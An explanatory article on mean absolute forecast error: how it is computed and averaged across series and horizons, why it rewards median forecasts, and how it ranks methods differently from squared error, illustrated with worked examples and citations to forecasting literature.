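# Mean Absolute Forecast Error: What It Measures, How to Compare It Across Series and Horizons, and Where It Misleads

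## What mean absolute error is and how it is computed

Mean absolute error (MAE) measures forecast accuracy as the average distance between forecasts and the values that later occurred, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. A bakery whose forecasts of daily bread sales miss by 6 loaves on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and 4 on Wednesday has an MAE of 4 loaves. Forecasters use MAE to choose between methods, to monitor a forecasting process over time, and to fit models.

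MAE applies to point forecasts, which are single numbers rather than ranges or probabilities. It is popular because it is easy to compute and is expressed in the units of the data, such as loaves, dollars or degrees. Using it to compare methods across many products or forecast horizons is harder, because the same forecasts can yield quite different averages depending on which errors are included.

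### Forecast error, origin and horizon

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, e = y − f. If a shop forecasts sales of 23 and sells 24, the error is 1, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The opposite convention is also common. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, subtracts demand from the forecast, so that a positive error means an over-forecast, and advises colleagues to agree on a definition before discussing errors. The choice does not affect the MAE, because the absolute value removes the sign.

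Two dates belong to every forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, define the forecast origin as the last known data point, from which the forecasting begins. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks. A planner who has data up to the end of December and forecasts March is working from a December origin at a horizon of three months. Where there are many products there is a third label, the series. With i for the series, t for the origin and h for the horizon, the error is

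e(i, t, h) = y(i, t + h) − f(i, t, h)

and the three basic measures, for any collection of N such errors, are

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |e(i, t, h)|

MSE = (1/N) × Σ e(i, t, h)²

RMSE = √MSE

MSE is the mean squared error and RMSE the root mean squared error. The sign Σ means "add up over all N errors".

### One short series by hand

Suppose a shop sold 20, 32, 41 and 27 bicycles in the four quarters of year 1. At the end of that year, it forecast sales for each quarter of year 2.

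| Quarter of year 2 | Actual | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 45 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 4 | 10 | 30 |

The MAE is 10/4 = 2.5 bicycles. The MSE is 30/4 = 7.5 squared bicycles, and taking the square root converts it back to bicycles, giving an RMSE of about 2.74. The RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size.

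Adding up the errors before taking absolute values would give 4 instead of 10, because the over-forecast in quarter 2 would cancel part of the other errors. The average of the signed errors, here 4/4 = 1, is called the mean error and measures bias. This shop forecast one bicycle too low on average. A biased forecast can still have a lower MAE than an unbiased one. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 has a mean error of zero and an MAE of 1, while a forecast that follows the alternation but is always half a unit too low has an MAE of only 0.5. Practitioners sometimes check for bias with a tracking signal, the running sum of errors divided by the MAE. As a rule of thumb, they suspect bias when it stays outside the range from −4 to 4. For the bicycle shop it is 4/2.5 = 1.6.

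Mean absolute error (MAE) is also called mean absolute forecast error, and business forecasters often call it mean absolute deviation (MAD). Statisticians, however, use "mean absolute deviation" for the average distance of a set of data from its own centre, usually the mean, with no forecast involved. The four sales figures of year 2 have a mean of 33.5 and lie 6.5 bicycles from it on average, so their mean absolute deviation is 6.5, while the MAE of the forecasts is 2.5. The two calculations would have been identical if the shop had forecast 33.5 in every quarter. Median absolute deviation is also abbreviated to MAD.

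### Held-out data and rolling origins

The bicycle forecasts are a fair test only because the shop made them without seeing year 2. *Operational Research* (2023), an encyclopedic survey of that field, gives this as the main rule of forecast evaluation: measure performance on data that played no part in fitting the model. A flexible enough model can fit past data almost perfectly, including the noise, and have an MAE near zero on that data while forecasting badly. To compare methods without waiting for new data, forecasters withhold the most recent stretch of data, forecast it from the earlier part alone, and compare the forecasts with the withheld values. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice*, recommend that companies do this with their own data instead of ranking themselves against industry surveys.

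There are two main ways to arrange such a test. With a fixed origin, as in the bicycle example, the forecaster forecasts everything after a single date. With a rolling origin, also called "time series cross-validation" or "prequential evaluation", the forecaster makes a forecast, moves the origin forward by a period and forecasts again, repeating this through the withheld data and refitting the model if that is what would happen in practice. Rolling takes more computing, but it yields several forecasts at each horizon and makes the result less dependent on one unusual starting date. It also makes mistakes easier, because observations that served as test data at one step become training data at the next. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that information about the future can leak into the fitting. For instance, a forecaster who picks the model's settings after looking at the whole series has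 spoiled the test.

### Naive forecasts as a yardstick

An MAE of 2.5 bicycles is hard to judge without a benchmark. The usual one is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value at every horizon: f(i, t, h) = y(i, t). The shop sold 27 bicycles in the last quarter of year 1, so the naive forecast for each quarter of year 2 is 27. Its absolute errors are 3, 8, 18 and 3, and its MAE is 8. Because bicycle sales are seasonal, a better benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same quarter a year earlier: 20, 32, 41 and 27. Its absolute errors are 4, 3, 4 and 3, and its MAE is 3.5. The shop's MAE is 69% lower than the naive forecast's but only 29% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, so comparing it with the naive forecast alone makes the improvement look larger. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that papers at leading AI conferences, some of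 them prize winners, make this kind of flattering comparison by testing new methods against non-seasonal ones on series that are obviously seasonal.

The plain naive forecast can also be hard to beat. Some series behave like a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock that averages zero. Nothing in the past helps predict the next shock, so the last value is the best available forecast, and any method that seems to do better does so by luck. Stock prices and wind speeds come close to this.

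### Three averages with one name

The formula for MAE does not specify which errors to sum. Rob Hyndman, a statistician who works on forecasting, distinguishes three settings: forecasts from one origin at many horizons, forecasts from many origins at one horizon, and forecasts of a single period for many series. In the notation above, the sum runs over h, t or i respectively, while the other two labels stay fixed.

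The table shows the naive forecast applied in all three ways. For the last row, suppose the shop also sells inner tubes and child trailers. From the last quarter of year 1 to the first quarter of year 2, inner tube sales fell from 410 to 380 and child trailer sales rose from 6 to 9.

| Setting | Errors in the average | Absolute errors | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One origin, many horizons | Bicycles, 1 to 4 quarters ahead from the end of year 1 | 3, 8, 18, 3 | 8 |
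| Many origins, one horizon | Bicycles, 1 quarter ahead from each of four successive origins | 3, 11, 10, 15 | 9.75 |
| One period, many series | Three products, first quarter of year 2 | 3, 30, 3 | 12 |

The two bicycle rows cover the same method, product and four quarters, but their MAEs differ. The one-quarter-ahead MAE is higher, even though errors usually grow with the horizon, because sales swing sharply from quarter to quarter, while 27 happens to be fairly close to three of the four values in year 2. In the last row, inner tubes account for 30 of the 36 units of error because the shop sells more of them. MAE depends on the scale of the data, so the largest series tends to dominate an average over unlike series.

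The appropriate average depends on the decision. A manufacturer who must order parts three months ahead needs the error at a three-month horizon, and one-month-ahead errors will make the forecasts look better than they are for that purpose. Fildes and Petropoulos list averaging across horizons among the key mistakes companies make in measuring accuracy, since it gives "a rosy picture", and they object equally to mixing the errors of important and unimportant products.

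Published results often combine the settings. *TimeRecipe* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning forecasters, defines MAE as an average over the steps of one forecast window. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) averages over test segments, steps and variables together for each prediction length, then takes the mean across lengths. This gives early steps more weight because they appear in more of the averages. If the lengths were two and four steps, each of the first two steps would have a weight of 3/8 in the final figure, and each of the last two would have a weight of 1/8. Readers therefore need a paper's definition of MAE to know what was averaged and with what weights.

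### The distribution behind a point forecast

A point forecast reduces a range of possible outcomes to a single number. Suppose a parts dealer thinks that next week's sales of a gear will be 0 with probability 0.3, 1 with probability 0.3, 2 with probability 0.2, 3 with probability 0.1, and 10 (if a repair chain places an order) with probability 0.1. These probabilities form the dealer's predictive distribution. Its mean, the probability-weighted average, is 2. Its median, the value at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, is 1, because the probability of selling 0 is 0.3 and the probability of selling 0 or 1 is 0.6.

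Both numbers are reasonable answers to the question "how many will you sell?" *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observe that people who ask for a "best prediction" rarely define "best", so some forecasters may report a mean and others a median. On average, the MAE is lowest for the median, whereas the MSE is lowest for the mean.

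### How widely forecasters use it

In the same article, Gneiting counted the error measures used in the 2008 volumes of twelve journals. He included every article that summarised forecasting performance with an average error or a direct transformation of one, such as the RMSE. The table below adds up his counts by field. Some articles appear in more than one column because they used several measures.

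| Field | Forecasting articles | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 57 | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| Statistics | 28 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Econometrics | 14 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Meteorology | 109 | 98 | 19 | 2 |
| All | 208 | 177 | 51 | 17 |

Absolute error appeared in about a quarter of the articles and squared error in 85%. In the two specialist forecasting journals, absolute error appeared in 40% of articles.

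Gneiting also collected four surveys of business practitioners. The share using absolute error was 19% in 1982, 25% in 1995, 20% in 2006 and 36% in 2007. The share using squared error fell from 27% in the 1982 survey to 10% or less in the later ones, while the share using absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the actual value, rose from 9% to between 44% and 52%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The 19% comes from *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods* (1982), for which Carbone and Armstrong asked people at a symposium in Quebec City to write down the criteria that forecasters should use. Fourteen of 75 practitioners named MAE, but Carbone and Armstrong wondered whether these stated preferences matched real ones. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) reports 18% for the same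 survey because it includes the 70 academics who also replied.

The 36% figure has a similar problem. The working-paper version of Fildes and Goodwin (2007), *Against your better judgment*, reports that 31.7% of 120 forecasters, most of them delegates at practitioner conferences in the United States, used the MAE. A quarter of the respondents named no error measure. A further 27.5% said they used the "average error", which measures bias, but Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some of them had confused it with the MAE. People who attend forecasting conferences are probably more interested in the subject than other company forecasters, so the true share of firms that measured nothing may well have been higher.

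Later surveys do not update the figure for MAE. *Supply Chain Forecasting* (Weller and Crone, 2012) surveyed 200 manufacturers but asked for errors only as mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and some respondents seem to have reported accuracy instead of error. Fildes and Petropoulos questioned 47 forecasters about obstacles to better forecasting and give no breakdown by measure. Blue Yonder's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a software vendor's argument against MAPE, cites a 2018 Gartner survey that found MAPE the most popular measure in sales and operations planning. This finding fits the older pattern but gives no share for MAE.

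Recent evidence of MAE's use in research comes from descriptions rather than counts. *TimeRecipe* treats MSE and MAE as the common pair for long-horizon forecasting but switches to scale-free measures for M4, a collection of series on very different scales. *Overlay_dx* (2026) lists MAE and RMSE among the measures forecasters use most.

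## Why minimising mean absolute error means forecasting the median

If a manager will judge the parts dealer's forecast of gear sales by MAE, the dealer should report the median, 1, rather than the mean, 2. This holds for any distribution, because no forecast has a lower expected absolute error than the median. Gneiting found in a simulation that a forecaster who reports the mean can have a higher MAE than someone who knows almost nothing about the data.

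### The slope of the expected error

The expected absolute error of a forecast f for an unknown outcome Y is E|Y − f|, the average distance between the two over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities are right, the MAE over many such forecasts will be close to this value.

Now raise the forecast by a small amount d. Each outcome below f is then farther away by d, and each outcome above f is closer by d. The expected error rises by d times the probability below the forecast and falls by d times the probability above it, so

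slope of E|Y − f| = P(Y < f) − P(Y > f)

If most of the probability lies above the forecast, the slope is negative and raising the forecast reduces the expected error; if most lies below, the slope is positive and lowering the forecast reduces it. The expected error is therefore smallest at the median. The dealer's expected error is 2.0 for a forecast of 0. Between 0 and 1 the slope is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the error falls to 1.6 at the median, 1. Between 1 and 2 the slope is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the error rises to 1.8 at the mean, 2.

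Counts such as gear sales put lumps of probability on single values, and the slope jumps there. A slightly different argument covers this case. Let m be the median, so that at least half of the probability lies at or below m and at least half lies at or above it. Compare m with some higher forecast f. If the outcome is m or less, f misses by exactly f − m more than m does. If the outcome is above m, f may miss by less, but the saving is never more than f − m. Hence

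E|Y − f| − E|Y − m| ≥ (f − m) × [P(Y ≤ m) − P(Y > m)] ≥ 0

The same reasoning in mirror image rules out any forecast below m.

Squared error behaves differently because

E(Y − f)² = variance of Y + (mean of Y − f)²

Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between the forecast f and the mean. The forecaster cannot change the variance, so expected squared error is smallest when f is the mean. Squared error gives distant outcomes more influence on the forecast than near ones, whereas absolute error gives every outcome equal influence, so only the number of outcomes on each side of the forecast matters.

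### Equally likely outcomes of 1, 2 and 9

Suppose the outcome will be 1, 2 or 9, each with probability one third. The median is 2 and the mean is 4.

| Forecast | Absolute errors | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 8 | 3.00 | 21.67 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 7 | 2.67 | 16.67 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 6 | 3.00 | 13.67 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 5 | 3.33 | 12.67 |
| 5 | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | 13.67 |

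Two forecasters who agree about the probabilities could report 2, the median, and 4, the mean, and each would score better than the other under one of the two measures. If the largest outcome were 90 instead of 9, the median would still be 2, but the mean would rise to 31.

A distribution can also have more than one median. With four equally likely outcomes of 1, 2, 6 and 9, every forecast from 2 to 6 has an expected absolute error of 3, so MAE does not distinguish between them. The mean is always a single number, in this case 4.5.

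When a distribution is symmetric, its mean and median coincide, so the choice of error measure makes no difference to the best forecast. When it is skewed, the gap between them can be small or large. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a moderately skewed gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.678. Forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the expected absolute error only from 1.05 to 1.08. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, plots a more skewed lognormal series, one whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. Its mean is about 4.5 and its median about 2.5, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the process could give either number.

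### Consistency and elicitability

The general theory starts with a scoring function, S(f, y), which assigns a penalty to a forecast f once the outcome y is known. Absolute error and squared error are both scoring functions. A scoring function is consistent for a summary, such as the median, if its expected value is never higher for that summary than for any other forecast:

E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(f, Y) for every forecast f and every distribution considered, where t is the summary

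Consistency alone is a weak requirement, since a function that gave every forecast a penalty of zero would be consistent for any summary. A strictly consistent function has its lowest expected value only at the requested summary. Gneiting takes the word "consistent" from the meteorologists Murphy and Daan, who wrote in 1985 about measures that fit the "directive" a forecaster has received.

Absolute error has company. Under mild smoothness conditions, the functions consistent for the median are those of the form

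S(f, y) = |g(f) − g(y)|

up to a constant factor, where g is any function that never decreases. Choosing g(y) = y gives absolute error. For positive data, choosing the logarithm gives absolute log error, |log f − log y|, which also has its lowest expected value at 2 in the example above. The median allows this freedom because it depends only on the order of the outcomes, and an increasing function leaves their order alone.

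For the mean, the statistician Leonard Savage identified the corresponding family in 1971:

S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

Here φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. Measures of this form are called Bregman functions. Setting φ(y) = y² gives y² − f² − 2f(y − f), which simplifies to (y − f)², the squared error. Setting φ(y) = −log y gives y/f − log(y/f) − 1, known as QLIKE, which econometricians use for volatility forecasts. Savage also showed that squared error is the only Bregman function, apart from constant multiples, that depends only on the forecast error. Raising the absolute error to the power 1.5, as a compromise between MAE and MSE, therefore gives a measure whose best forecast is in general neither the median nor the mean. Squaring the errors of the logarithms has a similar effect. With outcomes of 1, 2 and 9, the best forecast is their geometric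 mean, 2.62.

A summary is elicitable if some strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. The mean, the median and other quantiles, such as the level that demand exceeds one week in ten, are elicitable, but the variance is not. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of the two must have that value as well. The variance violates this condition because an outcome certain to be 0 and one certain to be 10 both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 25. Gneiting proved that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst cases, is not elicitable either, so no average penalty can rank forecasts of it in the way MAE ranks forecasts of a median.

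Measures that are consistent for the same summary all rank the correct summary first, but they can rank incorrect forecasts differently. The econometrician Andrew Patton demonstrated this, and *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) discusses it. For example, with outcomes of 1, 2 and 9, a forecast of 1.1 has a slightly lower mean absolute error than a forecast of 3 (2.97 against 3.00) but a higher mean absolute log error (0.93 against 0.87). Both measures are consistent for the median, and both rank the median, 2, ahead of either forecast.

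### A simulation with 100,000 forecasts

To show what goes wrong when forecasters and evaluators have different summaries in mind, Gneiting simulated the daily value of a volatile asset. The value on day t is the square of a normally distributed number Z(t) with a mean of zero and a variance σ²(t) that changes from day to day:

Y(t) = Z(t)²

σ²(t) = 0.20 × Z(t − 1)² + 0.75 × σ²(t − 1) + 0.05

A large value today makes a large value tomorrow more likely, and the variance averages 1 in the long run. Three forecasters predict each day's value one day ahead. The "statistician" knows the process and reports its true conditional mean, σ²(t). The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each.

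| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | σ²(t) | 0.97 | 5.07 |
| Optimist | 5 | 4.35 | 22.73 |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.96 | 7.61 |

The pessimist never changes the forecast and uses no information, but narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error. The statistician wins easily on squared error.

The reason is that the distribution is skewed. On a day when σ² is 1, the value has a mean of 1 but a median of only 0.455, and it falls below the mean 68% of the time. At the mean, the slope of the expected absolute error is therefore 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, so a lower forecast would do better. The statistician's expected absolute error on such a day is 0.97. Forecasting zero would give exactly 1, because the values are never negative and their average distance from zero is their mean. Even with full knowledge of the process, the statistician's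 expected error is only 3% lower than that of a forecast of zero. The pessimist's 0.05 is a poor guess at the median, since about 82% of values on such a day lie above it, and its expected absolute error is about the same as that of the mean.

A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knows the process as well as the statistician and also knows in advance which measure will be used. For absolute error he reports the median, 0.455 × σ²(t), and scores 0.86, 11% better than the statistician. For squared error he reports the mean, as the statistician does, and scores the same 5.07. He also beats the other three when Gneiting replaces absolute error with other measures from the median family.

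Gneiting chose an extreme case. If the distribution were symmetric, its mean would equal its median, so the statistician would have reported the median and the pessimist could not have won. Even in this case, the pessimist's mean absolute error is only 0.01 lower than the statistician's. But it is worrying that their errors are so close, because the statistician knows everything anyone could know about the next day and the pessimist ignores the data.

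### Announcing the measure or naming the summary

Gneiting proposes two remedies. An evaluator can announce the scoring function before the forecasts are due, so that each forecaster can work out the best response to it, as Mr. Bayes did. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask for a specific summary, such as the median, and score the answers with a function that is consistent for it. A scoring function is consistent for a summary exactly when that summary is an optimal forecast under it, so telling forecasters that they will be scored by MAE amounts to asking them for the median.

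Without either instruction, a score reflects both how much a forecaster knows and how they interpreted the word "best". With outcomes of 1, 2 and 9, two forecasters with the same beliefs could report 4 and 2, and the 0.67 difference in their expected absolute errors would come only from how they read the question. Gneiting therefore argues that collecting unspecified point forecasts and scoring them with an unspecified measure is "not a meaningful endeavor".

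There is evidence that forecasters read the question differently. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) introduces tests of whether forecasts are rational when nobody knows which summary the forecasters had in mind. The staff forecasts of US output in the Federal Reserve's Greenbook fitted best as means, or something near the mean. Individuals' forecasts of their own income fitted best as modes, the single most likely values. Judging those income forecasts by MAE would penalise people for correctly reporting their most likely income. When a distribution is symmetric or nearly so, the mean, median and mode lie close together, so the tests can hardly tell them apart, and confusing them does little harm.

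Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, applied this reasoning to the M4 forecasting competition. In his contribution to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), he argues that no point forecast is best in general, because the best summary of the predictive distribution depends on the measure. Many forecasting methods output a single number without producing a distribution, but Kolassa thinks the same holds for them, because a distribution is implicit in the method. The forecaster should decide which summary suits the task, then choose the method and the measure to match.

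Gneiting concludes that it "usually makes no sense" to judge one point forecast by several measures. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to use more than one measure, which Gneiting accepts provided that all the measures are consistent for the same summary. A report on median forecasts could therefore include both absolute error and absolute log error. Reporting MAE and MSE for a single set of forecasts is harder to justify when the data are skewed, since one forecast cannot be optimal for both. For competitions that use several measures, Gneiting suggests letting entrants submit a separate forecast for each.

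### What a fitted model aims at

Most point forecasts come from software, and the way the software fits its model largely determines which summary of the possible outcomes it produces. Least squares, the standard method, chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors on past data. If the past values are 1, 2 and 9 and the model is a constant, least squares gives their mean, 4, while minimising the sum of absolute errors gives their median, 2. In a model with explanatory variables, least squares estimates the mean outcome for given values of those variables, and minimising absolute errors estimates the median.

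Fitting a model by least squares can produce forecasts of the median if the data are logged first. Forecasters often take logarithms of sales or prices so that the variation does not grow with the level, fit a model to the logged series by least squares, and then exponentiate the forecasts. For example, past values of 1, 3 and 9 have logarithms of 0, 1.10 and 2.20, with a mean of 1.10. Exponentiating 1.10 gives 3, which is the median of the original values, while their mean is 4.33. The logarithms are symmetric, so their mean and median are equal. Exponentiating preserves order, so the median on the log scale becomes the median on the original scale. The mean does not carry over, because exponentiating stretches large values more than small ones.

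Forecasts that come back from a log scale are therefore too low on average, even when the model is correct. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014), a post by Hyndman, gives an approximate correction. If b is the function that undoes the transformation, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the forecast on the transformed scale, the mean on the original scale is roughly

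b(μ) + ½ × σ² × b″(μ)

where b″ is the second derivative of b, a measure of its curvature. Suppose a logged forecast corresponds to 100 units and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The median is 100. The approximation puts the mean at 100 × (1 + 0.125) = 112.5, and the exact figure for a lognormal distribution is 113.3. Forecasters who want a low MSE should make this correction, and those who want a low MAE should leave the 100 alone. SAS, a supplier of statistical software, offers both options: in its *Forecasting Process Details*, simply inverting the transformation gives what it labels the minimum mean absolute error prediction.

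Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, therefore recommend evaluating forecasts by the criterion used to optimise them. If the two criteria differ, they recommend deriving the predictive distribution first and taking the appropriate summary from it. Rostami-Tabar gives the same rule for machine-learning models, recommending MSE or RMSE for those trained on squared error and MAE for those trained on absolute error.

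Fitting by squared error can also produce median forecasts. In an earlier post carried by R-bloggers (2010), Hyndman explains that he would usually fit by squared error even when he wants medians. If the errors on the transformed scale look normal, least squares makes better use of limited data than least absolute errors, and the back-transformed forecasts are still medians. A forecaster can therefore fit a log model by least squares and correctly judge it by MAE on the original scale, unless the logged errors are still skewed.

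Choosing between models by MAE can also lead to median forecasts, even if none of the models was fitted by minimising MAE. A company that tries ten methods, all fitted by least squares, and keeps the one with the lowest MAE will tend to keep the one whose forecasts lie closest to the median. If most of the data are zeros, that can mean a forecast of zero. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) points out that some people treat fitting and evaluation as separate matters, so they see the choice of evaluation measure as harmless once the models exist.

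*From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) introduces a model for predicting the time until the next event in a sequence. For each event, it draws many samples from the model's predictive distribution and reports the MAE of the sample median and the MSE of the sample mean, which are the right forecasts for those two measures. It also reports the average distance between the individual samples and the true value, which favours models that understate the uncertainty. For example, if 1, 2 and 9 are equally likely, a model that samples them with the correct probabilities has an average distance of 3.56, while a model that always outputs 2 has an average distance of 2.67.

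By contrast, *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a study of language models adapted to time series, computes MSE and RMSE from the predicted median. Even a perfect model's expected MSE then exceeds the minimum by the square of the gap between its predicted mean and median. If the outcomes 1, 2 and 9 are equally likely, this adds 4 to the MSE, raising it from 12.67 to 16.67. The increase is small for models with nearly symmetric predictive distributions, so using the median can change a ranking by MSE when the data are skewed.

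It is less clear how often such mismatches change the outcome in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* tested on a large collection of data whether the choice of measure changes the ranking of methods, and whether fitting by one measure and judging by another makes forecasts worse. The discrepancies between measures were small. However, the study compared the average ranks of methods, and an average over many series can stay stable while the best method changes on the most skewed ones. The result gives some reassurance to a forecaster choosing a general-purpose method for a mixed collection of data, but much less to one whose series resemble Gneiting's asset, where the mean is more than twice the median.

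## How absolute and squared error rank the same forecasts differently

When the data are skewed, different forecasts minimize MAE and MSE. Even when the data are symmetric, the two measures can rank the same methods differently, because squaring gives large misses more weight. If method A misses by 2 units in each of four periods, while method B is exactly right three times and misses by 6 once, B has the lower MAE (1.5 versus 2) but A has the lower MSE (4 versus 9).

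| Method | Absolute errors | MAE | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 3 |

B has the lower MAE and A has the lower RMSE. A miss of 6 adds as much to a sum of absolute errors as three misses of 2, but it adds as much to a sum of squared errors as nine of them. B would have the lower MAE as long as its single miss stayed below 8, but the lower RMSE only if that miss were below 4.

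### How far apart the two can be

For any set of n errors,

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

The lower bound follows from the definition of variance: the variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Applied to the absolute errors, this gives

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

and a variance cannot be negative. For the upper bound, squaring the sum of the absolute errors gives the sum of their squares plus the products of every pair, and none of those products is negative. The sum of squares, n × RMSE², is therefore at most n² × MAE². The two are equal when a single period contains all the error, as for method B, where 3 = √4 × 1.5.

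The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much the sizes of the errors vary. The bicycle forecasts had an MSE of 7.5 and an MAE of 2.5, so the variance of their absolute errors was 7.5 − 2.5² = 1.25. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasting, proposes plotting each model with its MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of its absolute errors on the other, so that its distance from the origin is its RMSE. The gap does not show whether one miss or several caused the variation, or when they happened.

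If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the RMSE is σ and the expected absolute error is

E|e| = 2 × ∫ x × exp(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. MAE is then about 80% of RMSE. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, simulated normal errors with σ = 1, drawing five samples of each size. With only 4 errors per sample, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 and the MAE from 0.57 to 1.33. With 100 errors, every RMSE was within 5% of the true value, and with 100,000 the two measures settled at 1.00 and 0.80.

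Other distributions have other ratios, and the ratio falls as large errors become more prominent.

| Distribution of errors, centred on zero | MAE ÷ RMSE |
|---|---|
| Uniform (all sizes up to a limit equally likely) | 0.87 |
| Normal | 0.80 |
| Laplace (two exponential curves back to back) | 0.71 |
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.64 |

A ratio of MAE to RMSE well below 0.80 in a large sample suggests that a few errors are much bigger than the rest. Chai and Draxler mention earlier predictions of nitrogen dioxide levels whose RMSE was 1.63 to 2.29 times the MAE, which puts the ratio between 0.44 and 0.61. A ratio close to 1 can be a sign of bias, because if every forecast is too high by about the same amount, the absolute errors are all nearly equal. The mean error will show whether the forecasts are biased in this way.

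### Equal on one measure, unequal on the other

Two methods can have the same expected squared error and quite different expected absolute errors. Davydenko and Fildes compare method A, whose errors follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, with method B, whose errors are normal with variance 3. Both have a mean error of zero and an MSE of 3.

The density of A's errors is 6√3 / (π(3 + x²)²). The integral of x/(3 + x²)² from zero to infinity is 1/6, so A's expected absolute error is

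2 × (6√3/π) × (1/6) = 2√3/π ≈ 1.10

B's MAE is √3 × √(2/π) = √(6/π) ≈ 1.38. Dividing A's MAE by B's gives a relative MAE of √(2/π), or about 0.80, which by coincidence equals the ratio of MAE to RMSE for normal errors. A is therefore about 20% more accurate by MAE, even though the two forecasts have the same MSE.

About 61% of A's errors are smaller than 1, compared with 44% of B's, but 0.9% are larger than 6, compared with 0.05% of B's. Squaring gives those rare large errors enough weight to cancel A's advantage on the others. In an actual test the two MSEs would seldom be equal, because the squares of A's errors have infinite variance. A's MSE would usually be below 3 and occasionally far above it, so a ranking by MSE could depend on whether one of the rare large errors fell inside the test period.

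Diebold and Shin (2016), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance*, note that when errors are normal and unbiased, MAE and MSE depend only on the standard deviation, so they must rank methods identically. With bias, the rankings can differ. Suppose one method is unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 1, while another is about 0.9 too low on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The biased method has the lower MSE, 0.82 against 1, but the higher MAE, 0.90 against 0.80. Diebold and Shin mapped the combinations of bias and spread that produce such reversals and found the region small but not negligible. They expect more disagreement when errors are skewed or heavy-tailed.

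*QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark for time series forecasting, ranks models by MAE and by MSE across 232,200 evaluations. CrossFormer comes first on both, and the rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.733. *QuitoBench* treats this as confirmation that its findings do not depend on the measure, which is reasonable for the winner but less so for the other models. The reported p-value implies that there were ten models, in which case a correlation of 0.733 means that a typical model moved about two places between the two rankings.

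### The dispute over which to report

Climate and environmental scientists have argued about the choice between MAE and RMSE more openly than forecasters have. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, object that RMSE mixes the average size of the errors with the variation in their sizes and the square root of their number. In their example, several sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2, but the RMSE ranges from 2 (for errors of 2, 2, 2, 2) to 4 (for errors of 0, 0, 0, 8). They consider MAE the more natural measure of average error and want all comparisons of average error to use it.

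Chai and Draxler reply that this only proves that RMSE is not MAE. Someone could also hold the RMSE at 2 and let the MAE vary, for example with errors of 0, 0, 0, 4, whose MAE is 1. Their simulation also weakens the point about sample size. The upper bound on the RMSE, √n × MAE, rises with n, but the RMSE itself converges to the standard deviation of the errors if their variance is finite.

Willmott, Matsuura and Scott Robeson argued in 2009 that measures based on squares violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Distances of 2, 3 and 4 obey the rule, since 4 ≤ 2 + 3, but their squares do not, since 16 > 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler also point out that this example concerns MSE. RMSE is ordinary straight-line distance divided by √n, so it obeys the rule.

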